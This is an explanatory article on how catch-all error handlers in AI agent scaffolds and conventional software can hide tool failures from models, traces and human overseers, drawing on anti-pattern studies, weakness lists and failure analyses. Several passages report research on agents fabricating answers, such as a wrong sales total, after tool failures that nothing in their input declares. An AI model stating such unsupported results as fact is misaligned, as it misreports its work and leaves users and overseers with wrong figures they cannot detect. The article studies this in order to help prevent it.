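# Catch-all error handlers in AI agent scaffolds: do they hide tool failures from human overseers?

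## What is a catch-all handler, and who needs to know that a tool failed?

A catch-all handler is code that catches every kind of error in one place, including errors the programmer did not expect. Programmers write these handlers to keep a program running when part of it fails. Software engineers have long distrusted the practice because the program can keep running without anyone learning that an error occurred. They consider several forms of it anti-patterns, meaning common solutions that tend to cause trouble later.

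An AI agent is a language model that uses tools such as databases, web services and command lines. The model cannot operate these itself, so a surrounding program called the scaffold, or harness, runs each tool and returns the result. Tools often fail for ordinary reasons, and *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) lists missing file permissions, malformed database rows and scripts that exit with errors among them. Scaffolds often catch any error and carry on, so that the model can try again or take another route. The agent's overseer is the person responsible for its work, whether that is the user who asked for it, the operator who runs the service or an evaluator who tests it. The worry is that a handler written to help the model may keep the overseer from learning of failures that matter.

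### Exceptions and handlers

Python, Java and many other languages signal a failed operation with an exception. When the program detects an error, it "raises" an exception (in Java, "throws" it), which interrupts the normal flow of instructions. According to the Python documentation's *Execution model*, the surrounding code may handle the exception, and so may any code that called it directly or indirectly.

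Suppose function A calls function B, B calls C, and C tries to open a file that does not exist. C raises an exception, and the rest of C does not run. The runtime system then searches for code that can handle the exception, first in C, then in B, then in A. Dev.java's *What Is an Exception?*, a tutorial for Java programmers, uses the term "call stack" for this list of unfinished calls and describes the exception as an object that carries the error's type and the state of the program when the error occurred. If nothing on the stack can handle the exception, a simple program stops. Python then prints a traceback, which lists the calls that led to the failure and ends in a line such as "ZeroDivisionError: division by zero". Whoever is at the screen learns that something failed, and usually where.

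A programmer who wants to avoid the crash puts the risky lines in a `try` block and writes a handler below it, which begins with `except` in Python and `catch` in Java. According to the Python documentation's *Errors and Exceptions*, Python first runs the `try` block, and if no exception occurs, it skips the handler. If one does occur, Python abandons the rest of the block and checks whether the exception's type matches the type the handler names. If it does, the handler runs and the program continues after the whole `try` statement. Otherwise, the exception passes to the enclosing code.

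The handler cannot fix the cause and resume at the line that failed. At best, the program can run the whole block again. The value the failed line should have produced is therefore missing, and the handler's author has to decide what, if anything, to put in its place.

In Python, a handler for one exception type also catches all of its subtypes. A `TimeoutError` is a kind of `OSError`, which is a kind of `Exception`, so `except Exception` is a catch-all in practice. It lets through only a few signals that mean the program should end, such as the one Python raises when the user presses Ctrl-C. A bare `except:`, with no type after it, catches even those. OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, demonstrates this with a short script that divides by zero in an endless loop. Ctrl-C doesn't stop the script, so the user has to kill the process from outside.

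A catch-all handler also catches programming mistakes. Google's style guide for Python warns that a bare `except:` will catch misspelled names, and that a long `try` block makes it more likely that the handler "hides a real error". A handler over-catches when it catches more kinds of exception than its author meant to deal with.

The guides still allow some catch-all handlers. Google permits one that raises the exception again, or one at an isolation point that records the error before suppressing it. Ubuntu's *Handling exceptions* likewise tells developers to raise the exception again or log it, so that they do not hide bugs. OpenSSF is stricter. It considers even `except Exception` too broad and generally wants each handler either to recover or to raise the exception again.

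### The agent loop

A scaffold is ordinary software, and its tool calls raise exceptions like any other code. The unusual part is that a language model is waiting for the result. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the cycle, which engineers call the agent loop:

1. The scaffold sends the model the user's request and a description of each available tool.
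2. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments.
3. The scaffold runs the tool.
4. The scaffold adds the tool's output to the conversation and sends the whole of it back to the model.
5. The cycle repeats from step 2 until the model replies without requesting a tool, normally because it has a final answer.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One turn of the conversation can contain hundreds of tool calls and always ends with a message to the user, such as confirmation that the agent has added the requested file.

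The model never runs anything itself. It receives only the tool's description and the returned result, not the code in between. An exception in step 3 travels up the call stack, which doesn't include the model, so it reaches the model only if code in the scaffold catches it and turns it into text for step 4. Otherwise the loop breaks off and the model can't respond. Anyone who wants an agent to recover from failed tools therefore has to catch errors somewhere, and since tools can fail in ways that nobody listed in advance, a broad handler is the obvious choice.

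Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* shows how a scaffold can mark a tool result as an error by setting the `is_error` field to true. In the guide's example, a weather tool fails, the marked result contains a message that the weather service is unavailable, and the model replies to the user that it could not retrieve the weather. A failure that the model receives as an explicit error is a loud failure. However, the field is optional, and the scaffold's author decides what text goes with it. If the scaffold sends a normal-looking result instead, the failure is quiet, and the model has little information to work from. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) points out that an agent's answer can be no better than the tool results it reads.

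### A total with a region missing

The program below is an invented example. An agent has to total the orders from three regions, worth 12,000, 9,500 and 6,000, but the third region's server does not reply in time.

```python
orders = {"north": 12_000, "south": 9_500, "west": 6_000}

def fetch_orders(region):                  # the tool
    if region == "west":
        raise TimeoutError("no reply from the west server")
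    return [orders[region]]

def run_tool(region):                      # the scaffold
    try:
        return fetch_orders(region)
    except Exception:
        return []

print(sum(sum(run_tool(r)) for r in orders))   # prints 21500
```

The last line stands in for the model, which in a real agent would request the three calls and add up the results itself. The calls for north and south return their figures, but the call for west raises a `TimeoutError`. `fetch_orders` has no handler, so the exception passes to `run_tool`, where `except Exception` catches it and supplies an empty list, which adds nothing to the sum. The agent reports 21,500 instead of 27,500, about 22 percent too little, in the same wording it would use for a correct total.

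The empty list is a silent default, an ordinary-looking value that the handler returns in place of an error. It is misleading because a working server would return the same list if the west region had taken no orders. A model might check for a failure if the context makes it unlikely that a whole region sold nothing, but nothing in the list itself indicates an error.

The handler also catches too much. Its author presumably had timeouts in mind, but if a colleague later misspells `orders` inside `fetch_orders`, Python will raise a `NameError` for north and south. The handler will turn those errors into empty lists too, and the agent will report zero total orders.

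Without the `try` and `except` lines, the program would stop at the third call and print a traceback ending in "TimeoutError: no reply from the west server". It would print no total, so nobody would be misled by a wrong one. A real scaffold could catch the timeout and send that message to the model as an error. The model could then call the tool again, or report 21,500 for two regions and say that the figure for west is missing.

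### The model, the trace and the overseer

An error like this timeout has three possible receivers. The model needs it in order to retry or to admit the gap. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) concludes that an agent reports a failure honestly when its input declares one, and that fabrication comes largely from failures that nothing in the input declares. (A fabrication here is a wrong or unsupported answer that an agent states as fact after a tool failure. The 21,500 counts as one, although the model had no particular reason to doubt it.)

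The trace is the stored record of the run, with the model's messages, its tool calls and their results. People read it afterwards to find out what went wrong. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes it as the complete record of a trial and says that, for Anthropic's API, it is the full list of messages at the end of a test run. These messages include each tool result as the scaffold sent it to the model. If a handler has already replaced the timeout with an empty list, the trace contains an empty list, and a person reading it has no more evidence of the failure than the model had.

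The overseer needs the error to decide whether to rely on the work. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* gives a practical reason for this, which is that people or programs that use the output later can recover from a clearly reported failure but not from a silent fabrication. An overseer can also check the actual outcome without seeing the error. In an example from Anthropic's guide to evals, a flight-booking agent announces a booking, but the real outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Similarly, a user could find the missing 6,000 by comparing the agent's total with the west region's own books, though few users will repeat work they gave to an agent.

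What the handler does with the timeout determines which of the three learns of it. The table compares possible actions in the orders example, assuming that the handler logs nothing and that the trace contains only the messages between scaffold and model.

| What the handler does | Does the error reach the model? | Does it reach the trace? | Does it reach the overseer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises it again | Only if code further out passes it on | Only if code further out records it | Yes, if nothing further out catches it and the run stops |
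| Passes it to the model as an error | Yes | Yes, as the result of the call | Only if the model mentions it or the overseer reads the trace |
| Retries unseen, and the retry works | No | No | No |
| Returns a silent default | No, the model receives an empty list | No, the trace holds the empty list | No |
| Swallows it and supplies nothing | No, the model receives a blank result | No, the trace holds the blank | No |

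Adding a line of code that writes the exception to the trace would change every entry in the trace column to "yes". It would not change what the model sees, and it would help an overseer only if they read the trace.

Nobody learns of the failure from an unseen retry, but it is much less harmful than the silent default. If the second attempt succeeds, the agent reports the correct total of 27,500, though the operator might still want to know that the west server drops calls. Swallowing an error means catching it and continuing without passing it on or acting on it. A Python function that ends without returning anything yields `None`, so the sum in the last line of the example would fail with a `TypeError`. The program would at least stop, but the error message would point the programmer to the addition, not to the server that caused the problem.

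A handler can catch an error without hiding it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting models to tools. Its *Errors* page, for developers who write tools in TypeScript, explains that the MCP software kit catches nearly anything a tool's code throws and converts it into a result marked as an error. The model can read that result, so it can see that the tool failed even though the handler is about as broad as a handler can be.

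Under the same standard, other errors, such as the protocol error produced by a malformed request, go to the application that hosts the model. The developer page states that the model never sees these errors, while Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification itself, permits the application to pass them on and warns that the model is less likely to recover from them. The developer page advises developers choosing between the two channels to "Pick by audience."

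Both channels report errors to software. The specification recommends that applications pass tool execution errors to the model so that it can correct itself. For people, it recommends that applications show when the agent invokes a tool, ask for confirmation and log tool use for audit. A user who reads only the final message of a run with hundreds of calls depends on the model to mention any errors it received. If the agent in the orders example had received the timeout as an explicit error and answered 21,500 anyway, the trace would have shown both the error and the answer, but the user would still have had the wrong total.

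## Which exception-handling habits count as anti-patterns, and how common are they?

The handler that lost the west region's orders named a very broad exception type, caught errors its author had not anticipated, and returned an empty list as if the call had worked. Software engineers name these faults separately because a handler can have one without the others. *Studying the Prevalence of Exception Handling Anti-Patterns* (de Pádua and Shang, 2017) draws on earlier research to list 19 anti-patterns and counts them in real programs. Six of the 19 bear most directly on hidden failures.

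### Six anti-patterns

Each example below is a handler for a `try` block that calls `fetch_orders(region)`, the tool from the orders example.

Catch generic means naming a generic exception type, such as Python's `Exception`.

```python
except Exception as error:
    return f"ERROR: {error}"
```

This handler meets the definition, but it deals properly with everything it catches, because turning the exception into a message for the model is the right response to a timeout, a missing file or a misspelled name. Catching a broad exception type causes trouble when the right response depends on what went wrong.

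Over-catch, where a handler catches more than its author meant to deal with, doesn't require a generic type.

```python
except OSError:
    return fetch_orders(region)   # try again
```

The author probably had network trouble in mind, and retrying makes sense after a timeout. But Python also raises a kind of `OSError` when a program lacks permission to open a file, and retrying won't help then. A detection tool can't tell what the author intended, so as a proxy, de Pádua and Shang flag handlers that catch several different lower-level exceptions.

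Catch and do nothing is the plainest form of swallowing.

```python
except TimeoutError:
    pass
```

This handler catches a very specific exception type, but it still hides the failure. Suppose the `try` block stores each region's orders in a variable called `rows`, inside a loop that adds them to a running total. When the west server times out, `rows` still contains the south's orders from the previous iteration, so the program counts them twice and reports 31,000 instead of 27,500.

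An incomplete implementation is a handler that contains only a note to finish it later.

```python
except TimeoutError:
    pass   # TODO: decide what to do here
```

When the program runs, this behaves exactly like the empty handler. The comment only helps a programmer who happens to read the code.

Destructive wrapping replaces the exception with a new one and loses the original cause.

```python
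except TimeoutError:
    raise RuntimeError("could not load orders") from None
```

The calling code can still detect that something failed, but not that a server timed out, so it has no basis for deciding whether to wait and retry. The words `from None` keep the original exception out of the traceback. A programmer can preserve the exception by naming it after `from` instead, as OpenSSF does in its example of adding information to an error.

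Log and continue, which de Pádua and Shang call a "dummy handler", records the exception and does nothing else.

```python
except TimeoutError as error:
    logging.error("%s: %s", region, error)
```

Anyone who opens the log will see the timeout, but the program continues as it would after an empty handler, with the same stale `rows` and the same wrong total.

"Catch generic" and "over-catch" describe which exceptions a handler catches, while the other four describe what it does with them. Even a narrow handler can therefore hide an error completely.

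### From early research to official weakness lists

John Goodenough's 1975 paper *Exception Handling: Issues and a Proposed Notation* described exceptions as a way for an operation to alert the code that called it to a condition. A handler that swallows the exception keeps that information from going any further. For the over-catch and catch generic anti-patterns, de Pádua and Shang cite a 1997 paper by Miller and Tripathi on exception handling in object-oriented systems. In object-oriented languages, a handler for a broad exception type also catches any subtypes added later.

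The American nonprofit MITRE has also included generic catches since 2006 in its Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of the kinds of mistake that can make software vulnerable. The entry derives from a taxonomy that Katrina Tsipenyuk, Brian Chess and Gary McGraw published in 2005.

The current entry, MITRE's *CWE-396*, includes a Java example in which a call can raise three types of exception, and three separate handlers each write the same line to the log. If a programmer merges the handlers into one `catch (Exception e)` to tidy the code, the compiler will not report an unhandled exception when someone later changes the called code to raise a fourth type, even if that type needs a different response.

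The three handlers in the version that MITRE approves still only log the error and continue. De Pádua and Shang would count each as a dummy handler. In this entry, MITRE objects to the breadth of the catch, and a developer could narrow it while leaving users just as uninformed.

MITRE's *CWE-390*, the entry on errors detected without action, is more relevant to hidden failures. In one of its examples, a Java method reads a file inside a `try` block, and the handler contains only the comment "do nothing, but catch so it'll compile". If the file is missing, the method returns a null string. The comment refers to a Java compiler rule that rejects code that neither handles nor declares certain exceptions. MITRE recommends that a program fix the problem and try again, alert the user and continue, or alert the user and shut down cleanly.

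According to MITRE's *CWE-1069*, which covers empty exception blocks, a program with such a block continues as though nothing unusual had happened and records no evidence that could explain its behavior later. MITRE adds that in many cases an empty block may only indicate a quality issue. In the entry's corrected example, the handler catches a division by zero, logs it and sets the result to −1. Anyone who reads the log can see the error, but the −1 is still a silent default unless the programmer has arranged for it to mean "failed".

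Even specialists have had trouble distinguishing these faults. In October 2026 MITRE retired its "Unchecked Error Condition" entry. According to MITRE's *CWE-391*, the entry had combined empty catch blocks, unchecked return values and uncaught exceptions, and analysts had used it for any of them.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes a list of the ten main security risks for web applications. The 2025 edition includes a category called "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions", which SANS, a security training organization, describes as new that year. According to Secure Code Warrior's *New Risk Category on the OWASP Top Ten* (2025), the category covers applications that fail to prevent an unusual situation, fail to notice it, or respond to it poorly.

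MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025* lists 24 weaknesses, including generic catches, errors that are detected but not acted on, uncaught exceptions, and error messages that reveal sensitive information. A developer therefore can't avoid them all by catching fewer exceptions or by showing every error to everyone. The category also covers "failing open", where an error leaves a system less secure, for example by letting a user in because the password check crashed.

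### Counts from 16 Java and C# projects

De Pádua and Shang measured how common the anti-patterns are in 16 open-source GitHub projects, which they selected by popularity and number of contributors. Seven were written in C# and nine in Java, including the Spring Framework, Elasticsearch and four parts of the data-processing system Hadoop. Together the projects contained 11,797 `catch` blocks.

The researchers first parsed the source code to find each handler, which is enough to recognize an empty one. They then used exception-flow analysis to work out which exceptions the code in each `try` block could raise, and compared them with what the handler would catch. For this analysis they used documentation, explicit `throw` statements and, in Java only, the parser's information about exception types.

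The table shows the share of `catch` blocks with each anti-pattern. One handler can appear in several rows. De Pádua and Shang reported the first five medians, and the others are calculated from their figures for individual projects.

| Anti-pattern | Median project | Lowest and highest project |
|---|---|---|
| Unhandled exceptions (the handler misses some that could occur) | 40.8% | 9% to 70% |
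| Catch generic | 31.9% | 2% to 91% |
| Unreachable handler (it catches none that could occur) | 28.0% | 7% to 74% |
| Over-catch | 24.6% | 12% to 65% |
| Destructive wrapping | 22.3% | 0% to 42% |
| Log and continue | 9.9% | 5% to 31% |
| Catch and do nothing | 9.0% | 3% to 31% |
| Catch and return null | 6.7% | 0% to 20% |
| Incomplete implementation | 0% | 0% to 0.4% |

The highest figure has little to do with hidden failures. An uncaught exception crashes the program, and somebody notices. An unreachable handler can't hide a failure because it never runs.

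Empty handlers, which do nothing with the exception, were rare by comparison. The researchers remark on this because an earlier study by Yuan and colleagues had listed them among three patterns that could cause catastrophic failures. Their nine percent share is still not negligible, and it varied widely between projects. Eclipse JDT Core, which provides Java tooling for the Eclipse programming environment, left 31 percent of its handlers empty. Those roughly 517 handlers made up well over a third of all the empty ones in the study. Incomplete implementations were even rarer than empty handlers, with 12 in the sample.

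The share of generic catches depended heavily on the language. They made up at least 45 percent of handlers in every C# project and at most 34 percent in any Java project. De Pádua and Shang point to the Java compiler, which forces programmers to deal with certain exceptions, and to programming environments that suggest the specific type to catch. C# has no such rule. Differences between applications and libraries were not statistically significant.

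Destructive wrapping, by contrast, was more common in Java, with a median of 31.6 percent compared with 1.8 percent in C#. Java's rule may be partly responsible here too, since converting an exception to another type is one way to avoid declaring it. The Java figure may also overstate the harm, because the study defines the pattern as passing the exception on as a new exception, which includes wrappers that keep the original cause attached.

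An exception flow is one route by which an exception can reach a handler. Among over-catching handlers, 84 percent of those in C# and 60 percent of those in Java had more than one over-caught flow, and the most for any handler was 43. A single response is unlikely to suit so many different situations, unless it is simply to report the error.

Generic handlers also differed from specific ones in which other anti-patterns they contained. De Pádua and Shang suggest that programmers who don't know which exceptions to expect also don't know how to handle them, so they only log them. A follow-up, *Revisiting Exception Handling Practices with Exception Flow Analysis* (2017), cites earlier work that offers some support. Several studies found that developers consider exception handling hard to learn and tend to avoid or misuse it. Another found exception documentation rates of 20 percent for infrastructure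 software, 15 percent for libraries and 2 percent for applications. Without documentation, a programmer has no list of exceptions to catch, so catching `Exception` is easier.

These figures count handlers in source code, not the errors those handlers hid. One empty handler around a call that fails every day can hide more errors than a hundred empty handlers around calls that never fail.

### The evidence on Python

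Many agent scaffolds are written in Python, but recent studies of Python don't measure how common exception-handling anti-patterns are. *Secure Coding Guide for Python (pyscg) First Release* (2026), OpenSSF's May 2026 announcement of its guide for Python developers, lists improper exception handling and insufficient logging among the pitfalls that continue to appear in real applications, but gives no frequencies. Research on handlers themselves has continued in Java. *CatchAll* (2026), which presents a system that uses a language model to help write handlers, examined 3,200 Android repositories and found that `try`-`catch` blocks account for over 85 percent of explicit exception-handling code. That figure doesn't show how many of the blocks hide errors.

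*Comparing ML-Specific and General Python Code Smells Across Project Characteristics* (Agh, Cimendag and Wagner, 2026) comes closest to a large count for Python. The researchers ran Pylint, a program that checks Python code for likely mistakes, on 279 open-source machine-learning projects with almost 18 million lines of code. Excluding warnings about imports, style and documentation, the 20 most frequent included unused arguments and functions with too many arguments, but none concerned exception handlers.

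This is weak evidence that Python programmers handle exceptions well, because Agh and colleagues ranked warnings by how often they occurred, and most programs have far more functions than handlers. In a program with 1,000 functions and 20 handlers, all 20 handlers could be too broad and the warning about them could still rank far from the top of the list.

C# may be the better guide to Python, because neither language requires programmers to handle or declare exceptions. If so, generic catches are probably common in Python. But this is a guess based on one shared feature, and it is little help in estimating how many Python handlers hide the error.

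### What a static check can and cannot show

De Pádua and Shang's tool and Pylint both use static analysis, which examines source code without running it. Such tools are good at recognizing the form of a handler. In *Poor error handling*, GitHub documents a check for empty `catch` blocks in C# and rates its precision as very high. GitHub reasons that an empty block may be acceptable in languages whose compiler can require a handler for an exception that will never occur, but that it is normally a mistake in C#.

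Programmers can easily satisfy a check on a handler's form without fixing anything. Qt's *CWE 1069* documents a similar check with an option, off by default, to accept an empty block if it contains a comment. With that option on, the comment "this can never happen" is enough to pass. The three Python checks that OpenSSF lists for its rule on exceptions flag only a bare `except:`, so a programmer can silence them by adding the word `Exception`.

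All of these miss the handler from the orders example, which catches `Exception` and returns an empty list, because it is neither bare nor empty. A search for handlers that return null would also miss it, because an empty list isn't null. A check for generic catches would find it, but would also flag the handler that returns `f"ERROR: {error}"` to the model. Both handlers catch `Exception` and return a value, so to tell them apart, a reviewer has to know how the receiving code or the model will interpret that value.

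Exception-flow analysis can also list the errors that might reach a handler, if the documentation is complete. De Pádua and Shang acknowledge that missing documentation may have affected their results. Source code analysis cannot show whether anyone reads the log.

Making a tool fail on purpose while the program runs gives a more direct answer, because the tester can see who receives the error. Ordinary test suites trigger failures less often than one might expect. *Exceptional Behaviors* (2026) analyzed 17.9 million calls made by the tests of 25 Python systems. About a fifth of the methods that ran raised an exception at least once, and among those, the median method did so in only one call in ten.

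## What harm have bad error handlers done in ordinary software?

Researchers have to start from failures that users reported and work back to the code to measure the damage that bad handlers do. Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) did this in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* for five widely used systems that spread data over many machines: the databases Cassandra, HBase and Redis, the Hadoop file system HDFS, and Hadoop MapReduce, which divides large computations among machines.

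### Tracing 198 failures to their causes

The five projects' issue trackers listed 17,216 failures. Yuan and colleagues kept only tickets from 2010 onward with a priority of "Major" or higher. They also dropped tickets where the same person reported the problem and took on the repair, since these often came from test systems. They then drew 198 of the remaining failures at random. Two researchers separately studied each failure's logs, source code, patch and developer discussion before agreeing on its cause. The team also reproduced 73 of the failures.

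They called a failure catastrophic if it kept all or most users from using the system normally, for example through an outage or large data loss. There were 48 of these, 21 of them in HBase. That is a lot for systems designed to survive the loss of individual machines.

In 92 percent of the catastrophic failures, the software detected a non-fatal error and signaled it explicitly, usually with an exception, but the code that handled the error did the wrong thing. Yuan and colleagues found only one error that developers had failed to check for, in Redis. Bad handling played a part in only 25 percent of the milder failures. They cite a similar pattern in an older study of IBM's MVS operating system, in which faulty error recovery caused 21 percent of all failures between 1986 and 1989 but 36 percent of those with high impact.

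The 92 percent figure for the worst failures covers every kind of wrong response, not only hidden errors. The table gives the full breakdown, with failure counts calculated from the published percentages.

| What was wrong | Share of the 48 | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| The handler ignored the error (it was empty or only wrote to the log) | 25% | 12 |
| The handler caught too much and shut the system down | 8% | 4 |
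| The handler contained a "TODO" or "FIXME" comment | 2% | 1 |
| The mistake was specific to the system, but any test that ran the handler would have exposed it | 23% | 11 |
| The handler had a complex bug | 34% | 16 |
| The error handling was not at fault | 8% | 4 |

Yuan and colleagues call the mistakes in the first three rows trivial because a reviewer could spot them without knowing how the system works. These mistakes account for 35 percent of the catastrophic failures. Simple tests of the error handlers could have caught these mistakes and those in the fourth row, which together account for 58 percent of the catastrophic failures.

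One of the complex bugs caused an HDFS failure in which a client with faulty memory reported that almost every block of data it read was corrupt. The central server treated these reports as correct and marked good blocks as permanently lost for all users. Checking the form of the error handlers would not have found this bug.

These shares are rough because the sample has only 48 cases. The 95 percent margin of error for the share of ignored errors is about 12 percentage points either way. A large part of the sample also comes from HBase.

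### Ignored errors and needless shutdowns

One of the ignored errors destroyed data in HBase. When a table section, called a region, grows too large, HBase splits it in two. It first removes the old region's entry from its index and then creates the new regions. In one case an unreliable file system caused an exception between these steps. Translated into Python, the handler looked roughly like this:

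```python
try:
    split(region)
except Exception as error:
    logging.error("split failed: %s", error)
```

HBase wrote the line to its log and carried on, although the old region was gone and no new ones had replaced it. The developers fixed the bug by adding a retry to the handler. They kept the catch-all, which had caught an exception that a narrower handler might have missed. The damage occurred because the program continued as though the split had worked.

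The over-catch cases went wrong in the opposite way. Each machine that stores data for HDFS has to register with the central server, and the developers wanted a machine to shut down if its software version was incompatible. But their handler caught `Throwable`, the broadest type a Java handler can catch, and exited on any error. When a brief glitch at the central server raised a different exception, every storage machine shut down.

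This failure was serious, but nobody could have overlooked it. All the over-catch cases in the study's "trivial" group ended in a shutdown, so they show that a broad handler can overreact to a minor error. These cases make up about four of the failures counted in the 35 percent, and they are not evidence that catch-all handlers conceal errors.

The 12 ignored errors are the relevant evidence, along with the single "TODO" case, because its handler also logged the error and left necessary work undone. That handler caused MapReduce jobs to hang after a rare restart, and a user reported having to log in to each of 4,000 machines to kill leftover processes.

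The developers had logged all but one of the ignored errors. The handlers hid these errors from the rest of the program, which then acted on a false assumption. A person with access to the log could still have found the logged errors, though it might have taken some work. When Yuan and colleagues reproduced failures with as little activity as possible, the median failure produced 824 log messages, not counting those from starting and stopping the system.

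### Searching for the same mistakes with Aspirator

To see how widespread the trivial mistakes were, Yuan and colleagues built Aspirator, a static checker for Java programs. It works out which exceptions each handler can catch and gives a warning in three situations:

- The handler is empty or only writes to the log.
- The handler contains "TODO" or "FIXME".
- The handler can catch several different exceptions and shuts the program down.

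An empty handler can be correct. A programmer may set a variable to null, try to assign it a value inside a `try` statement, and check afterward whether it is still null. Aspirator detects this pattern and doesn't report it. For their tests, the researchers also excluded missing-file exceptions, which rarely indicated a real problem, and errors raised while a program was shutting down.

The researchers first ran Aspirator on the systems they had studied. Fixing what it found would have prevented 33 percent of the catastrophic failures in the four Java systems. But they had derived its rules from those same failures, so this result mainly confirms that the tool works.

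Running Aspirator on current versions of nine systems, including five that had not supplied any of the failures, was a better test. Among 36,745 handlers, it found 121 that the researchers judged to be bugs, meaning the handling could clearly lead to a failure. They classed another 379 as bad practices because they couldn't determine the consequences, and 115 warnings were false alarms. Ignored errors made up 455 of the 500 bugs and bad practices.

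The researchers reported 171 cases to the developers, who fixed 73 and confirmed another 70. Together these are the 143 "bugs and bad practices" in the paper's summary. Developers rejected 17 and did not answer the rest. A fix or confirmation shows that the developers thought the code was wrong, but not that it had harmed any user. One developer wrote, "I fail to see the reason to handle every exception".

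Some of the confirmed bugs could have done real damage, including one in HBase that could have lost data by swallowing an exception. A programmer had left the handler empty except for the comment "Will never happen". The code in the `try` block created a time range from a timestamp to the same timestamp plus one. If the timestamp was already the largest number its variable could hold, adding one would produce a negative number, so the range would end before it began and the code would raise an exception. The developers fixed the bug.

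Cassandra had the fewest bugs per handler, with two in 4,365. Its code mostly passes exceptions upward to a few high-level functions that deal with them. Two of its 40 sampled failures were catastrophic, compared with 21 of 41 for HBase. This fits the idea that careful error handling prevents the worst failures, but the two databases can differ in many other ways.

Programmers often know that a handler is unfinished. The engineer George Neville-Neil, writing as KV, responded to the study in a 2017 column for the magazine *ACM Queue*. He argued that most people regard only the part of a program that does its main job as "the code", so they write error handling last and with the least interest. If the compiler requires a handler, a hurried programmer can satisfy it with a "TODO". When Yuan and colleagues ran Aspirator on its own source code, it found five empty handlers that they had added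 only to make the program compile.

### How a rare mistake can cause many of the worst failures

The three trivial patterns were rare in de Pádua and Shang's 2017 count, partly because the two studies use different definitions. Yuan and colleagues count a handler that only logs as ignoring the error, while de Pádua and Shang put it in a separate category. Together, de Pádua and Shang's two categories make up about 19 percent of handlers in the median project, 9 percent in HDFS and 11 percent in MapReduce. Both studies covered HDFS and MapReduce.

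The other two patterns are rare. There were 12 incomplete handlers, and de Pádua and Shang's figures imply only about 20 that over-catch and abort.

A rare pattern can still account for many failures if it is much more dangerous than the alternatives. Suppose a system has 1,000 handlers and each catches one error a year. Of these, 950 are careful, and only one error in 1,000 gets past them and causes an outage. The other 50 ignore their errors, and one ignored error in 50 causes an outage. The careful handlers then produce 0.95 outages a year and the careless ones produce 1, so 5 percent of the handlers cause just over half the outages. (These numbers are invented.)

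In the same example, 49 of the 50 careless handlers do no visible harm in a typical year, so a developer looking at any one of them has good reason to expect no trouble from it.

The harm a bad handler does also depends on where it runs. Every HDFS storage machine ran the same handler that caught `Throwable`, and all of them depended on the same central server, so one mistake could stop the whole cluster at once. An identical handler in a tool that one person runs once a month would have stopped only that tool.

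### Do files with bad handlers have more bugs?

Catastrophic failures are unusual, so a second approach looks at ordinary bugs. De Pádua and Shang (2018), in *Studying the Relationship between Exception Handling Practices and Post-release Defects*, asked whether source files with more anti-patterns were more likely to contain a bug that developers fixed after release. They studied two Java projects, Hadoop and the database library Hibernate, and one C# project, the website manager Umbraco.

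Large, complicated and frequently edited files tend to have more bugs, whatever their handlers look like. The researchers therefore began with a statistical model that predicted bugs from a file's size, complexity and history. They then added measures of 17 anti-patterns and basic information such as handler size, and checked whether the predictions improved. They started with the 926 files in Hadoop, 478 in Hibernate and 321 in Umbraco that contained exception-handling code, and discarded a few with missing data.

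In the table, model fit runs from 0 to 1, and a higher number means the model better explains which files had bugs. The last column shows how much the predicted probability of a bug rose when the researchers raised a measure to 10 percent above its average.

| Project | Fit before | Fit after | Anti-patterns with a significant link to bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbraco | 0.09 | 0.18 | Catch generic (10.5%, see below), log and continue (2.9%) |
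| Hadoop | 0.33 | 0.35 | Ignoring an interrupted thread (1.4%), log and throw (0.3%) |
| Hibernate | 0.21 | 0.23 | Log and continue (0.8%) |

Most anti-patterns, including empty handlers and over-catch, had no significant link to bugs in any project. The improvement in fit was small in the two Java projects. It was larger in Umbraco, but the original model had explained very little there.

The 10.5 percent figure for generic catches is weaker evidence against catch-all handlers than it looks, because the measure was so closely correlated with the number and size of a file's handlers that the researchers treated these measures as a group. A file may have scored high because it had many handlers rather than broad ones. Contrary to what the usual advice would predict, Hadoop files that relied more on handlers for specific exceptions had more bugs, with an effect of 7.5 percent.

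The evidence against log and continue is the strongest, since it appeared in two projects. But the Hibernate result was barely statistically significant, and with about 20 candidate measures in each model, one such result could easily arise by chance. Log and throw records the exception and then passes it on, so it doesn't hide the error, though the same error can appear in the log several times.

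Wrapping exceptions was associated with fewer bugs in Hibernate. De Pádua and Shang found that 72 percent of the wrappers around Java's general database exception converted it into a type that was easier for developers to understand.

De Pádua and Shang say that their results cannot establish cause. Programmers might write both more bugs and more careless handlers in a difficult part of a program because they don't fully understand what can go wrong there.

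### Retries that make things worse

The HBase developers repaired their failed split with a retry, a common response to a temporary fault, but retries can also go wrong. In *If At First You Don’t Succeed, Try, Try, Again...?*, Stoica, Sethi and colleagues (2024) examined 70 retry bugs from popular open-source systems, including Hadoop, HBase, Elasticsearch and Kafka. They searched issue trackers for words such as "retry" and "resubmit" and selected bugs from April 2018 to November 2023 that developers had accepted and either fixed or written a patch for.

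Thirty-six percent of the bugs concerned whether to retry, 33 percent concerned when and how often to retry, and 31 percent concerned how to retry without corrupting the program's data. Developers labeled 15 percent of the bugs "blocker" or "critical" and another 65 percent "major".

Broad exception types contributed to the first group. One Hadoop policy retried every `IOException`, Java's general type for input and output errors. Like Python's `OSError`, this type includes permission denials. In another Hadoop bug, the programmers had correctly excluded permission denials from the retry, but other code could wrap a denial in a more general exception, which the program did retry. The developers fixed the bug by checking the original exception, which was still attached to the wrapper.

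A similar handler in Hive, a data warehouse system, caught any exception from a task and put the task back in the queue. It handled the exception from a user's cancellation the same way as a failure, so canceled tasks started again.

Retrying too little also caused trouble. In nine of the 17 bugs with a wrong retry policy, the program retried an operation that had no chance of succeeding, and in the other eight it gave up on one that could have worked. When an update to a library used by HBase introduced a new temporary error, HBase's developers did not notice for more than a year that their program failed to retry after it.

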